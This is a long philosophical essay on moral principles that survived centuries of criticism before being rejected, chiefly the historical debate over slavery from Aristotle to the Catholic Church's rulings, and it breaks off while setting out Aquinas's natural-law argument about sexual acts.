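# Moral principles that survived centuries of scrutiny before being rejected

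## What it means for a moral principle to survive criticism

A moral principle is a general claim about what is right, wrong, permitted or owed, from which verdicts on particular cases follow. Learned people defended some such principles against able critics for centuries before later generations rejected them. Many philosophers, theologians and jurists held that one human being may own another. Writers on natural law, the tradition that derives moral rules from the purposes or goods that belong to human nature, condemned certain sexual acts as always wrong. Many of the same people denied women and animals full moral standing, the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake. Either these principles had more merit than most people now allow, or they lasted for some other reason.

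The usual way to criticise a principle is to look for a case that it gets wrong. Plato gives a short, early example in *Republic*. The old and wealthy Cephalus remarks that the best thing about money is that it lets a good man die without owing a sacrifice to a god or cash to a man. From this Socrates draws a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then imagines a man who takes weapons from a friend, who later goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates thinks everyone would admit that returning them would not be just, and Cephalus agrees at once. The case was well chosen because, as Plato's translator Paul Shorey notes, banks were rare and returning a deposit was antiquity's standard example of just conduct.

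The weapons case is a counterexample, a real or imagined case in which a principle gives a verdict that seems wrong. If the principle is true, the man ought to return the weapons. He ought not to return them, so the principle is false. This argument is valid, but it persuades only someone who accepts that the man ought not to return the weapons. Someone who accepts the principle can validly conclude instead that he ought to return them, and logic alone does not settle which argument to accept.

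A defender therefore has three replies. Cephalus takes the first and gives up the principle. His heir Polemarchus takes the second and amends it. Following the poet Simonides, he says justice is giving each person his due, which means good to friends and harm to enemies. Socrates points out that people misjudge each other, so this rule would have them harm good men. Polemarchus amends the rule again by defining a friend as someone who both seems good and is good.

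Nobody in the dialogue tries the third reply, which is to reject the verdict on the case ("biting the bullet"). A strict enough defender of property rights might have said that the weapons belong to the madman and that he should have them. Modern philosophers often reply this way. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer (2005) recalls H. J. McCloskey's objection that utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever has the best consequences, might require a sheriff to frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. McCloskey thought this objection decisive. Singer answers that such an argument works only as long as nobody challenges the judgment about the case, and that a theory could clash with all our ordinary judgments and still be better than its rivals.

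### Missed, dismissed and unheeded

A moral principle survives criticism if learned people still accept it afterward. Their acceptance is separate from whether the principle is right and from whether anyone enforces it. Belief in a principle and the law based on it can each outlast the other.

Suppose a city lives by Cephalus's rule, and the mad friend is a telling case against it. If nobody there ever thinks of the case, it is a missed counterexample. If a critic raises it and the city's jurists explain it away, replying that madness does not cancel ownership or that the man is not as mad as he looks, it is a dismissed counterexample. If the jurists grant that one should keep the weapons from him, but the courts go on ordering their return because lenders are powerful and want no exceptions, it is an unheeded counterexample. Strictly, the jurists in this last case no longer hold the principle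 in full, so only the practice and its old formula survive.

These three failures leave different evidence. A historian can find a dismissal in the reply to the critic, and an unheeded case in the concession. A missed case leaves no record, so no one can be sure that every critic missed it, since someone may have raised it in words that haven't survived. More argument might have helped the city that never thought of the madman, but it would do little for the city whose jurists had already conceded the point. *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, by Agnes Tam, disputes a long-standing view among philosophers that pure reasoning is the key to large moral changes because it exposes inconsistencies and falsehoods in the status quo. Unheeded counterexamples are an obvious difficulty for that view.

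An assumption shared by a principle's defenders and critics can keep them from finding a counterexample or from accepting one. Polemarchus's rule that justice means helping friends and harming enemies is an example. At first Socrates presses him on who counts as a friend or an enemy. Neither man questions whether a just man can owe anyone harm, and while both assume he can, no story about a harmed enemy can count against the rule. Later Socrates asks whether a good man harms anyone at all. He argues that harming people makes them less just, and that a just man cannot use justice to make others unjust. Polemarchus gives in. Shorey comments that helping friends and harming enemies was the formula of traditional Greek morality and that Plato was the first to get beyond it.

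Socrates' argument against Polemarchus depends on the shared assumption that justice is the specific excellence of a human being. Polemarchus grants this in half a line, but a less agreeable partner might have refused. Criticism always has to start from something both sides believe, which is a problem when that shared belief is itself the error.

### Reflective equilibrium and an old complaint

Most moral philosophers now use a method that Polemarchus would recognise. They adjust principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit, and call the result reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman proposed the procedure in 1955 for the rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and made it prominent in ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

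Reflective equilibrium begins with considered judgments, which for Rawls are those a person makes when calm and well informed, with some confidence and nothing to gain or lose by the answer. The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgments and, where a principle and a judgment clash, revises whichever seems less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on reflective equilibrium gives an example of a judgment that people revise. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some change their minds when they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lives, need not treat one person worse than another.

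A person reaches narrow reflective equilibrium when their principles fit the judgments they already had, with at most small corrections. Wide reflective equilibrium also involves considering rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about persons and society. Ideally a person would consider all of these, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

Critics have long complained that the method can only tidy up the judgments it starts from. David Weissbord sets out the original versions of this complaint in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Singer asked in 1974 why one should not assume that our judgments come "from discarded religious systems, from warped views of sex and bodily functions", or from customs that a group once needed to survive. Richard Brandt wrote in 1979 that the method may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices", and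 asked whether one coherent set of fictions is supposed to be better than another. R. M. Hare had already mocked the "cosy unanimity" of Rawls and the readers who share his opinions.

If everybody in a past society, including its critics, learned the same judgments from the same teachers, then fitting principles to those judgments will give back what the teachers taught in a neater form. Rawls's filters might help a little, since the rule against judging where one stands to gain would exclude a slaveholder's opinion of slavery. But the rule that excludes judgments held with little confidence could make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality, and the filter discards that judgment before it can affect the person's principles. A critic may have only a hesitant judgment of this kind to begin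 with.

Defenders of the method answer that the complaint applies only to the narrow version. In the wide version, the discovery that a judgment comes from superstition or self-interest is itself a background theory that can count against the judgment. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop this version, added the condition that a background theory gives a principle extra support only if people have grounds for the theory apart from the judgments the principle already fits. A theory of natural hierarchy that people believe because they are used to masters and slaves therefore adds nothing to the case for slavery. Defenders also argue that the complaint applies to Brandt, who wanted to choose principles using desires that had survived criticism by facts and logic alone, because the society that shaped our judgments also shaped our desires.

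Singer has since accepted that the wide version escapes the charge of conservatism, but he thinks it does so "at the cost of making it close to vacuous", because it admits every kind of argument. Michael Schmidt replies in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge* that the method does exclude any belief that one treats as beyond revision. Schmidt seems right, but this helps little with the historical question, because people who are free to question everything may still fail to question what none of them doubts.

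### What "rejected" and "mistaken" mean

Saying that people have rejected a principle reports a change of opinion, and that change has gone further in some cases than in others. Almost everyone now rejects slavery in principle, but Catherine Wilson points out in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* that many individuals cannot be said to believe it is wrong, and that slave labour continues in mines and factories. Few learned people still deny women full moral standing. Many people reject the natural-law principles about sex, but serious philosophers and theologians still defend them. People have only partly rejected the exclusion of animals, since many who think an animal's pain matters for the animal's own sake also think it permissible to kill the animal for food. Neither the survival of a principle nor its rejection proves whether it is true, and opinion on sex and animals could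 still move in either direction.

Calling a past principle mistaken is a stronger claim, and what it implies depends on what moral judgments are. Moral realists hold that such judgments are true or false whatever anyone thinks, so for them slavery was wrong when Aristotle defended it, and he failed to see this. They must explain how they can be sure, given that reflective people with much the same emotional make-up were sure of the opposite. Their opponents have a different problem, because if a moral judgment only expresses the preferences of one's group, "the ancients were mistaken" means little more than that one's own group disapproves. Subjectivists, who base moral truth on people's own attitudes, can easily explain why their moral beliefs are reliable, but Nicholas Smyth argues in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that they may have to say the same of people who sincerely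 thought slavery just. Quasi-realists also start from attitudes, but try to justify ordinary talk of moral truth and error. They explain a moral error as an attitude that its holder would lose as his outlook improved. Andy Egan objects in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that on this account each of us must think that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that he himself cannot. Wilson, who looks for a position in between, argues that humanity has learned over the centuries that slavery is wrong, and that to deny ancient slavery was wrong is to imply that we have learned nothing, though this will persuade only those who already regard the change as learning.

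### Rival explanations of long survival

Anyone who calls a long-lived principle mistaken has to explain how so many capable people came to believe it. Smyth calls this a theory of error, and thinks realists and anti-realists both need one. He imagines Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. If a thousand people agree with her and one does not, she can keep trusting her eyes. If ten thousand people with normal sight then disagree, good eyesight no longer explains why she is right, because they have it too. She has to find some relevant difference between herself and them. Similarly, our capacity to reason cannot by itself explain why we see what Aristotle missed. It is also not enough to say that false moral beliefs die out because they make societies unstable, since by Smyth's estimate civilisations lived with such beliefs for roughly 10,000 years.

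There are five main candidates for explaining why a principle lasted, and each leads one to expect something different in the evidence.

1. The principle had merit. Its defenders had good answers, the supposed counterexamples were not telling, and the later rejection was the error. In that case the answers should still look good to people who have no stake in the matter.
2. It had merit under conditions that later changed. Brandt allowed that a moral tradition might be the vestige of something once useful. One would then expect opinion to shift soon after the circumstances did, without much need for a new argument.
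3. Defenders and critics shared an assumption that hid or disarmed the best objections. Critics should then turn out to grant the crucial premise in their own writings, and the principle should weaken once people begin to doubt that premise.
4. Interest and power protected it. Jay Garfield (2005), asked why people took so long to see that slavery is wrong, answered that self-interest can drive ideology and that "ideology grounded in material interest dies hard". Wilson adds groundless fear, such as the fear that art and science would end without a leisured class living off slaves. This explanation fits best with counterexamples that people conceded and then ignored.
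5. The principle met too little real scrutiny. Centuries went by, but few people tested it, later writers copied earlier ones, and those who could have supplied the telling cases had no place in the discussion. The record should then contain few objections that critics reached on their own.

More than one of these can be true of the same principle. Interest may have spread an assumption, and powerful people can keep scrutiny thin. Merit and shared assumption are the hardest to tell apart, since in both cases the defenders' answers satisfy everyone present. Distinguishing them requires the judgment of people who never held the assumption, or a record of how the principle fared after others dropped the assumption.

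## The written debate over slavery

Slavery had critics before it had a philosophical defence. Around 350 BC, Aristotle reported in *Politics* that some people thought a master's rule was contrary to nature. They argued that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that such a law is unjust because it interferes with nature. Aristotle does not name them, but an ancient commentator quotes the orator Alcidamas as saying that God left all men free and nature has made nobody a slave. Aristotle replied to the critics with his theory that some people are slaves by nature, which learned Europeans were still quoting two thousand years later.

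### Aristotle's natural slave

Aristotle starts from the household, which needs property to run. This property includes tools, some of which are alive. A ship's pilot, for example, uses a lifeless rudder and a living lookout. Aristotle remarks that masters would not need slaves if shuttles wove cloth by themselves. He defines a slave as a living tool who belongs wholly to someone else. This describes the institution without justifying it, and he then asks whether anyone is fit for such a life by nature, or whether all slavery violates nature.

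Aristotle answers by analogy. Wherever parts make up a whole, he argues, one part rules and another obeys, and both benefit. The soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites, human beings rule tame animals and men rule women. In his view, when two people differ as much as soul differs from body, or man from beast, the lower one is a slave by nature and does better under a master. Unlike an ox, such a person can follow someone else's reasoning, but he cannot reason for himself, and in a later chapter Aristotle denies him any power of deliberation.

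The argument comes to this:

1. If a human being cannot direct his own life by reason, it is right, and good for him, that a master should direct it.
2. Some human beings cannot direct their own lives by reason.
3. So it is right that some human beings are slaves.

The argument depends largely on the second premise. One would expect Aristotle to support it by pointing to actual slaves, but he recognises the difficulty. He says that nature intends to give slaves strong bodies for labour and free men upright ones for politics and war, but that the opposite often happens, and that the beauty of a soul is harder to see than the beauty of a body. He also says that good parents ought to have good children, but that nature cannot always achieve this.

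These admissions protect the theory from counterexamples. A critic might point to a slave who runs his master's estate. There were many, and Aristotle himself mentions stewards who look after the household while their masters do philosophy. Aristotle can reply that this man is a slave only by law, perhaps a captive, and that nobody said he ought to be one. If the critic points instead to a free man who bungles everything, Aristotle can reply that he is a natural slave whom nature failed to mark. Since Aristotle gives no independent test for a slavish soul, the master's opinion has to serve as the test.

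The same admissions that protect Aristotle's theory also prevent anyone from using it to show that a particular slave deserves his condition. Aristotle grants that his opponents are partly right about captives, since the cause of a war may be unjust, and says that master and slave have no common interest where only law and force join them. Read strictly, this condemns much of the slavery he saw around him, but he does not draw that conclusion. Later in *Politics* he recommends offering all slaves freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if they cannot live without a master. He promises to explain this recommendation but never does.

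### Contrary to nature, and lawful

Roman jurists agreed with Aristotle's opponents that slavery was contrary to nature, but still treated it as lawful. Justinian's *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law from 533, preserves the jurist Florentinus's definition of slavery as an institution of the law of nations by which one person comes under another's ownership, contrary to nature. The law of nations meant the rules that all peoples were thought to share. For these lawyers, "contrary to nature" described how slavery began and did not make it void. They also justified slavery in passing by deriving *servus* (slave) from *servare* (to save), because generals spare their captives' lives and sell them.

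Christians believed that God had made nature, so they could not treat it so lightly. Around 380 Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now central Turkey, preached on a boast in Ecclesiastes about buying slaves. In this sermon, the fourth of his *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*, he argues from Genesis that God gave human beings rule over animals and not over each other. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, find three premises in the sermon: human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God made them owners of the non-rational creation only. Gregory then tries to work out the price of a slave. He reasons that every human being is lord of the earth and that a person's property is sold with him, so the buyer must also pay for the land, the sea and the islands. He asks what proof of ownership would remain if moths ate the contract, and adds that master and slave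 breathe the same air and turn into the same dust.

Scholars disagree about whether Gregory wanted abolition. Hart (2001), in *The 'Whole Humanity'*, knows of no other ancient text that condemns slavery so fiercely. Seneca and John Chrysostom complained of brutal or arrogant masters, whereas Gregory treats owning people as sinful in itself. But Hart also thinks that abolition never came up, because hardly anyone could imagine an economy without slaves. Ilaria Ramelli reads the sermon as a rejection of slavery in law as well as in practice. Huffmaster (2019), in *Slavery as a Foil*, objects that Gregory never tells his hearers to free anyone. The sermon moves on to gold, usury, music and wine, and Huffmaster thinks Gregory brought in slavery to make a point about God's authority and human pride. Gregory may have sincerely condemned slavery without asking his hearers to free their slaves. Either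 way, his premises imply that nobody may own a human being. His brother Basil, also a bishop, owned slaves and held that slavery was good for them.

Augustine, a generation younger, accepted Gregory's main premise, though he shows no sign of having known the sermon. In *City of God* he writes that God meant human beings, as rational creatures, to rule over animals and not over one another, and that slavery came into the world as a penalty for sin. Dore (2016), in *Sömürgeci İspanyol Amerikası’nda Aristotelesçi Doğal Köle Kavramı*, a study of the idea of the natural slave in Spanish America, points out how far this is from Aristotle, since for Augustine no one is a slave by the nature in which God first created us. Augustine's account is just as hard to refute as Aristotle's, because if all human beings are sinners, a slave's good character can't show that the penalty is undeserved. Augustine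 considers the case of a pious man who falls captive to a wicked master, and answers that God uses the victories of the wicked to humble the people they defeat.

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas brought Aristotle back into the debate. Dore shows that in *Summa contra Gentiles* Aquinas ranks people by their share of reason, on a scale from beasts to angels. He says there that people with strong bodies and weak minds seem fitted by nature to serve. He is more careful in *Summa Theologiae*, where he writes that there is no natural reason why one man rather than another should be a slave, and that slavery rests on its usefulness to both master and slave.

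A Christian could by then defend slavery by appealing to the slave's incapacity, to sin, to usefulness or to capture in war. An objection to one of these grounds did not affect the others. The grounds do not fit together well, since Aristotle thought slavery natural and Augustine thought it a result of nature's corruption. This weakens the possible reply that a true principle naturally has several supports. People kept the conclusion for 1,600 years while changing their minds about the reasons, so it is fair to suspect that the reasons were not what convinced them.

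### Valladolid

In April 1550 the emperor Charles V halted Spanish conquests in the Americas until a panel had heard the arguments for and against them. When the debate opened that August, the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda spoke for three hours in favour of war, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. His opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former slaveholder who had become bishop of Chiapa. Formally the panel had to decide whether Spain might subdue the Indians by force in order to preach to them afterwards, but Sepúlveda's leading argument was that they were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense.

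Las Casas attacked this argument in four places. He first denied that all barbarians are natural slaves. His *Apologetic History of the Indies* distinguishes four kinds of barbarian: people of any nation who behave with savage cruelty; people who lack writing or whose speech sounds strange; people who live scattered in the wild without law or society; and non-Christians. It identifies only those who live without law or society as the natural slaves of *Politics*, Book I. His replies to Sepúlveda, translated in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes 2023), place the Indians among the people with strange speech and no writing, along with the ancient Spaniards and the Three Wise Men.

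Las Casas also disputed the facts. He argued that the Indians had kings, judges, markets and cities, and that the Peruvians had built far better highways than the Roman ones he had seen. Sepúlveda had never crossed the Atlantic and, according to Church Life Journal's *The New Black Legend of Bartolomé de Las Casas*, based his view of the Indians on the work of the royal chronicler Oviedo. Las Casas thought Sepúlveda should have asked the missionaries. Aristotle had said that nature sometimes fails to achieve its aim, but Las Casas wrote that calling a whole continent irrational implied that God had been careless in making an immense number of souls.

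*In Defense of the Indians* contains Las Casas's boldest objection, that even if the Indians really were dull, nobody could rightly force them to obey cleverer people. He reasoned that natural law obliges us to do many things that no one may compel us to do. We ought to imitate good men, for instance, but no one may enslave us for failing to. He also gave his Spanish audience a counterexample from their own history. An ancient historian had called the Spaniards themselves barbarous and wild before Augustus conquered them, and Las Casas asked whether the Romans would have been right to share them out in lots and work them to death in the mines.

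Sepúlveda answered in his dialogue *Democrates secundus* that the Indians' cities and laws prove only that they are not bears or monkeys, wholly without reason. His argument relies on Aristotle's definition of a natural slave as someone who can follow reason without having it. Almost any achievement short of the observer's own is consistent with that definition.

Las Casas also made concessions. He agreed that Spain should convert the Indians, that its kings had a rightful title over the Indies, and that captives in a just war could be enslaved. But he argued, as Teaching Social Studies' *Bartolomé de Las Casas* explains, that the Spaniards' wars were not just. Whether he also accepted that natural slaves exist is disputed. Dore holds that he rejected the whole idea, and the passage about dull Indians supports her, as does another in which he rejects Aristotle's view on hunting barbarians.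 Yet the *Apologetic History* says that people who live without law or society are slaves by nature, and repeats without protest that the wise may track them like animals and put them to use. He seems to have kept Aristotle's category but placed almost nobody in it. That was probably good tactics before a panel that revered Aristotle, but it meant others could still use the category later.

An earlier proposal by Las Casas had already shown the harm these concessions could do. In 1516 he proposed compensating colonists for the loss of their Indians by letting them import slaves, Black and white, from Castile. According to *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, a translated chapter of his *History of the Indies*, the colonists promised to free their Indians in return for a dozen Black slaves each, and the Council licensed 4,000 for four islands. By the time of writing, he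 thought that more than 100,000 had reached the Indies, yet the Indians never got their freedom. Writing of himself in the third person, Las Casas says he had believed the Africans "justly captive". He later discovered that the Portuguese were seizing them unjustly and that European demand for slaves was setting off wars in Africa to supply it. He feared that neither his ignorance nor his good intentions would excuse him before God.

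Las Casas's regret was real and severe, but it came from learning that the Africans taken from Guinea had not been captured in a just war. He still accepted the rule that captives taken in a just war could be enslaved. He had applied it to Africans without checking the facts, while he was checking every claim made about the Indians. His retraction could do little good because the *History* was not printed until 1875.

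### Captives of a just war

By then, the most respectable justification for slavery was capture in war. Jean Bodin, a French jurist, attacked it in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576). Some people called it charity to spare a captive's life and keep him as a slave. Bodin answered that this was the charity of thieves and pirates, who boast of giving life to the people they have not killed. He also responded to the argument that slavery could not have lasted so long, among so many peoples, if it were against nature. Almost every people, he replied, had once sacrificed human beings, and had done so with a show of piety. His reply shows that the age and spread of a practice are poor evidence that it is right, though it does not prove slavery wrong. Bodin opposed sudden emancipation, however, and wanted masters to teach their slaves a trade first and free them gradually.

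Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who helped found international law, repeated the argument from mercy half a century later. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he agrees that nobody is a slave by nature, apart from some human act. But he writes that the law of nations lets a captor in a formal war enslave everyone he captures, and their descendants, whichever side is in the right. The purpose of this rule is to give captors a reason not to kill their prisoners. In a separate chapter, Grotius says that a conscientious captor may enslave people only in a just war and within limits. A slaveholder could cite the first passage for his legal rights and ignore the second.

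The Atlantic trade made even owners' legal title to their slaves hard to believe. Two Capuchin friars, Francisco José de Jaca and Epifanio de Moirans, met in Havana in 1681 and refused absolution to owners who would not free their slaves and pay them for their past work. Both had begun to write before the authorities arrested them and sent them to Spain. They examined the recognised grounds for enslavement, such as just war, crime and birth to a slave mother, and found that none held for the Africans in America. In 1685 the Council of the Indies, which governed Spain's colonies, advised the king that America could not do without slaves, and that long custom, which the Church had tolerated, settled the question of conscience. A year later the Holy Office in Rome, the Church's guardian of doctrine, ruled that no one may seize harmless Africans by force or fraud, or buy people taken that way.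 It also ruled that their owners must free and compensate them, but the trade went on as before.

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery that cited no scholars. They reminded their neighbours that people at sea feared being captured and sold by the Turks, and asked how Christians who bought Africans were any better. They cited the golden rule and asked whether slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them enslaved. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to handle and referred it to a higher meeting. The yearly meeting declined to judge it because so many other places were involved. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid slaveholding among themselves until 1776.

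John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government*, published the year after the Germantown protest, gives a much narrower justification for slavery than Grotius's. Locke says that a person cannot sell himself into slavery, because he has no power over his own life to sell. But an unjust aggressor forfeits his life, and the victor may delay killing him and use his labour instead. Locke therefore describes slavery as a continuing state of war between a lawful conqueror and a captive. He adds that the conqueror gains no such power over the captive's wife and children, because they have not forfeited their lives. This rules out hereditary slavery, and with it nearly the whole colonial system, but Locke never mentions the children born into slavery on plantations. He held shares in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves, and had served as secretary to the proprietors of Carolina, whose constitution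 gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves.

### Hume's footnote and Beattie's reply

When the older claims to own slaves looked weak, some defenders of slavery again argued from nature, this time on the basis of skin colour. They liked to quote a footnote that David Hume, who disapproved of slavery, added to his essay *Of National Characters* in 1753. Hume wrote that he suspected "the negroes, and in general all the other species of men" of being naturally inferior to whites. He claimed that no people other than whites had ever produced a civilised nation, or even one individual eminent in action or thought.

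Hume's claim covered every individual, so a single exception would disprove it, and he knew of a possible one. People in Jamaica talked of a Black man "of parts and learning", Francis Williams. The son of a free and prosperous Black merchant, Williams had studied in England, belonged to Lincoln's Inn, and wrote Latin verse. Hume, who had not met him, thought people probably admired him for very slender accomplishments, like a parrot who speaks a few words plainly.

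Hume dismissed Williams as a counterexample by comparing him to a parrot. He did not dispute that Williams said learned things, only that they were evidence of learning. Since a parrot can be taught to say anything, Williams could not have disproved this by saying more. Hume's reason, that people overpraise prodigies, may sometimes be a good one. But he applied it without looking at any of Williams's work, even though he had told readers in an essay on miracles to proportion belief to evidence.

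James Beattie, professor of moral philosophy at Aberdeen, answered Hume in *An Essay on the Nature and Immutability of Truth* (1770), where he also criticized Aristotle for inferring a grave moral error from partial experience. Beattie argued that the Britons and the French had been as savage two thousand years earlier as any people Hume had in mind, so a nation's present condition was little evidence of what it could become. He added that nobody could know that no Black individual had ever been eminent without being acquainted with all of them. He called Hume's claim about nations false, because the empires of Mexico and Peru could not have been governed, nor a capital built in the middle of a lake, without people eminent in both action and thought. Africans and Americans also had arts that Europeans would find hard to copy, he wrote. Beattie asked what anyone could expect of a slave who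 cannot read, may do only what his master commands, and has no friend on earth, and he compared calling such a man inferior to calling an ordinary European inferior for not having made himself king.

Hume kept revising his essays until his death in 1776, and the 1777 edition has a different footnote. It drops the other "species of men" and suspects only Black people of inferiority. Hume had written that there never was a civilised nation of any complexion other than white; he now says there scarcely ever was a civilised Black nation. The historian John Immerwahr has argued that Hume was answering Beattie, which seems right, since the changes remove only the claims that Mexico and Peru refuted. Hume kept the comparison to a parrot. Like Polemarchus redefining a friend, he gave up only the part of the rule that the counterexample touched. That is reasonable when a generalisation is well supported,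 but this one had little support left except the absence of exceptions, and Hume had ruled those out himself.

### The practice that produces its own evidence

Beattie's point about the friendless slave became one of the most popular antislavery arguments of the century. It was meant to defeat the position that people may enslave anyone who naturally lacks a certain capacity, and that Black people naturally lack it (Jorati 2025, *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*). Antislavery writers often granted that the slaves they saw were ignorant, idle or dishonest, but denied only that they were so by nature.

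In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau agreed with Aristotle that some people are born for slavery, but said Aristotle had mistaken the effect for the cause. Rousseau argued that anyone born in slavery is born for it because slaves lose everything in their chains, including the desire to escape them.

An owner gives a slave child no schooling, no wages and no prospect of another life. The child grows up unable to read and does no more work than he must. The owner then cites the ignorance and idleness as proof that the child was never fit for anything else, and sees no reason to school the next one. In 1740 South Carolina made it a crime to teach a slave to write, which removed possible counterexamples. Several Black writers thought that owners knowingly kept slaves in this condition. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave whose autobiography appeared in 1789, says that owners thought it necessary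 to keep slaves ignorant. He also borrows the old idea of slavery as a state of war, and asks how masters who force people to live in such a state can complain that their slaves are not honest or faithful. Las Casas had seen something similar two centuries earlier. He wrote that the conquest had wrecked Indian society, and that Spaniards who arrived afterward mistook the result for the Indians' natural way of life.

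Someone who meets Black people only as slaves cannot tell whether race or slavery explains what he sees. He needs to compare them with free Black people or with slaves of other races, and Jorati shows antislavery writers looking for such cases. John Wesley pointed to free Africans in Africa, and Noah Webster to white slaves in Europe who had the vices attributed to Black slaves. Anthony Benezet, who taught Black pupils in Philadelphia, found their talents as varied as those of white pupils. In 1794 Absalom Jones and Richard Allen, Black clergymen who had grown up enslaved, proposed that white readers test the question by raising a few Black children with the same care and prospects as their own. John Stuart Mill later made a similar argument about women. None of this required new science, so a Greek in Aristotle's day could have run a similar experiment to learn whether slaves were born or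 made.

The argument had a weakness that its users were slow to notice. They disputed only the word "naturally", not the idea that people unfit for freedom may be kept from it. If that idea is right, it hardly matters how people became unfit. Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia physician who attacked slavery in print, held that slaves who had been ruined by slavery should remain in it "for the good of society". Jefferson compared freeing people who had the habits of slavery to abandoning children. Condorcet, another opponent of slavery, warned that sudden freedom would reduce slaves to misery. Even Absalom Jones told Congress in 1799 that he and his fellow petitioners were not asking for the immediate emancipation of all slaves, since many lacked the education for it, though he may have said so for strategic reasons. Rousseau himself ends his passage by blaming the victims: "Force made the first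 slaves, their cowardice perpetuated them."

Jorati adds that most of these writers accepted the ugly descriptions too readily, though a few did not. Jefferson, himself a slaveholder, argued that a man whom property law does not protect has little reason to respect it, and may justly take a little from someone who has taken everything from him. Diderot and a collaborator wrote that slaves deceive their masters because nobody owes a tyrant the truth. On this view, much of the behavior cited as evidence of bad character was a sensible response to being enslaved.

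Hasan-Birdwell (2025), reviewing Jorati's *Slavery and Race*, an earlier book on the same debates, thinks that Jorati finds natural slavery in too many places, including in authors who never use the term or engage with Aristotle. In her view, this obscures the greater concern of British abolitionists and natural-law writers with slavery by war and the violation of natural rights. This is a good objection to any claim that the whole institution depended on Aristotle's theory. It doesn't affect the point about circular evidence, since an owner who had never read Aristotle could still mistake the effects of his treatment of enslaved people for their nature.

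### The rulings of the Catholic Church

Popes condemned particular kinds of slavery long before the Church condemned slavery itself. Paul III declared in 1537 that no one might deprive the Indians of their liberty, and Gregory XVI denounced the slave trade in 1839. After both statements, the Church still held that some titles, or legal grounds for owning a slave, were just. On 20 June 1866, six months after the United States had abolished slavery, the Holy Office answered questions from a missionary bishop in Ethiopia. It wrote that slavery considered in itself is "not at all contrary to the natural and divine law" and that there can be several just titles to it. A Catholic could buy or sell a slave, provided he did not endanger the slave's life, morals or faith and checked that nobody had taken the slave's liberty unjustly.

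The instruction shows what was left of the principle after centuries of criticism. It does not appeal to natural slavery or racial theory, and its conditions would have ruled out most of the slave trade. It retains only the claim that one person might, in some circumstances, rightly own another. The Church soon rejected that claim too. Leo XIII condemned slavery in a letter to the bishops of Brazil in 1888, the year Brazil abolished it. The Second Vatican Council listed slavery in 1965 among practices that dishonour the Creator, and in 1993 John Paul II cited that list to illustrate acts that are evil in themselves, whatever the circumstances.

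Catholics disagree about whether this was a reversal. The judge and historian John Noonan thought it was. Cardinal Avery Dulles replied in 2005 that the Church had never approved the chattel slavery it now condemns, and that milder forms of servitude may still be defensible in some societies. If "slavery" means only a duty to work for someone, Dulles has a point and part of the old principle may be true, but the Holy Office was answering questions about buying and selling people.

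### What became of the objections

Defenders of slavery dismissed both the cities Las Casas cited and Beattie's case for Black ability, which covers Francis Williams without naming him. They had decided in advance that whatever these people did fell short of real reason. Gregory's argument also counts as dismissed, though nobody is known to have answered him. Augustine weakened it by accepting its premise about Genesis and adding a doctrine of punishment, which most Christian critics of slavery also believed. Bodin's jibe about pirates was dismissed only in a loose sense, because later writers neither refuted nor conceded it and went on calling it merciful to enslave a captive.

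More of the objections went unheeded than were refuted. Roman lawyers admitted that slavery was against nature. In 1686 the Holy Office accepted the substance of Jaca and Moirans's argument about stolen Africans. The Germantown protest was referred to a series of committees, but no one offered a counterargument. Locke himself had conceded the objection about slaves' children. Historians therefore have to look partly beyond the arguments to explain why slavery ended when it did.

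A counterexample that critics missed is harder to find. The best candidate is a pair of brothers, one sold as an infant and the other raised free. If slavishness is inborn, they should grow up much alike. If they don't, Aristotle has the cause backwards, and slavery makes people slavish. No surviving ancient critic raises this case against him, although Homer, whom Aristotle quotes in the same book of *Politics*, had already written that Zeus takes away half a man's worth on the day he becomes a slave. Jorati hears an echo of that line in Equiano's words.

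## The natural-law argument about sexual acts

Critics of slavery could usually publish, preach or petition, though some suffered for it. Questioning the Christian condemnation of certain sexual acts was riskier, and for centuries the best statement of the objections was by Thomas Aquinas, who set them out in order to refute them.

### Aquinas's argument

The chapter on fornication in *Summa contra Gentiles*, which Joseph Rickaby translated in *Of God and His Creatures*, opens with the modern-sounding objection that a man wrongs nobody by sleeping with a consenting woman who has no husband and is under nobody's control. On this view, he does not wrong the woman because she may dispose of her own person. Aquinas does not think it is enough to answer that the couple offend God. We offend God, he says, only by acting against our own good, so he has to show what good the couple damage.

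His argument runs as follows:

1. It is good for a thing to attain its end, and bad for it to be diverted from that end.
2. This is true of each part of a human being, and of each human act, as well as of the whole person.
3. Semen exists for the sake of generation, unlike sweat or urine, which the body only needs to get rid of.
4. So anyone who deliberately emits semen in a way that makes generation impossible acts against the human good, and sins.

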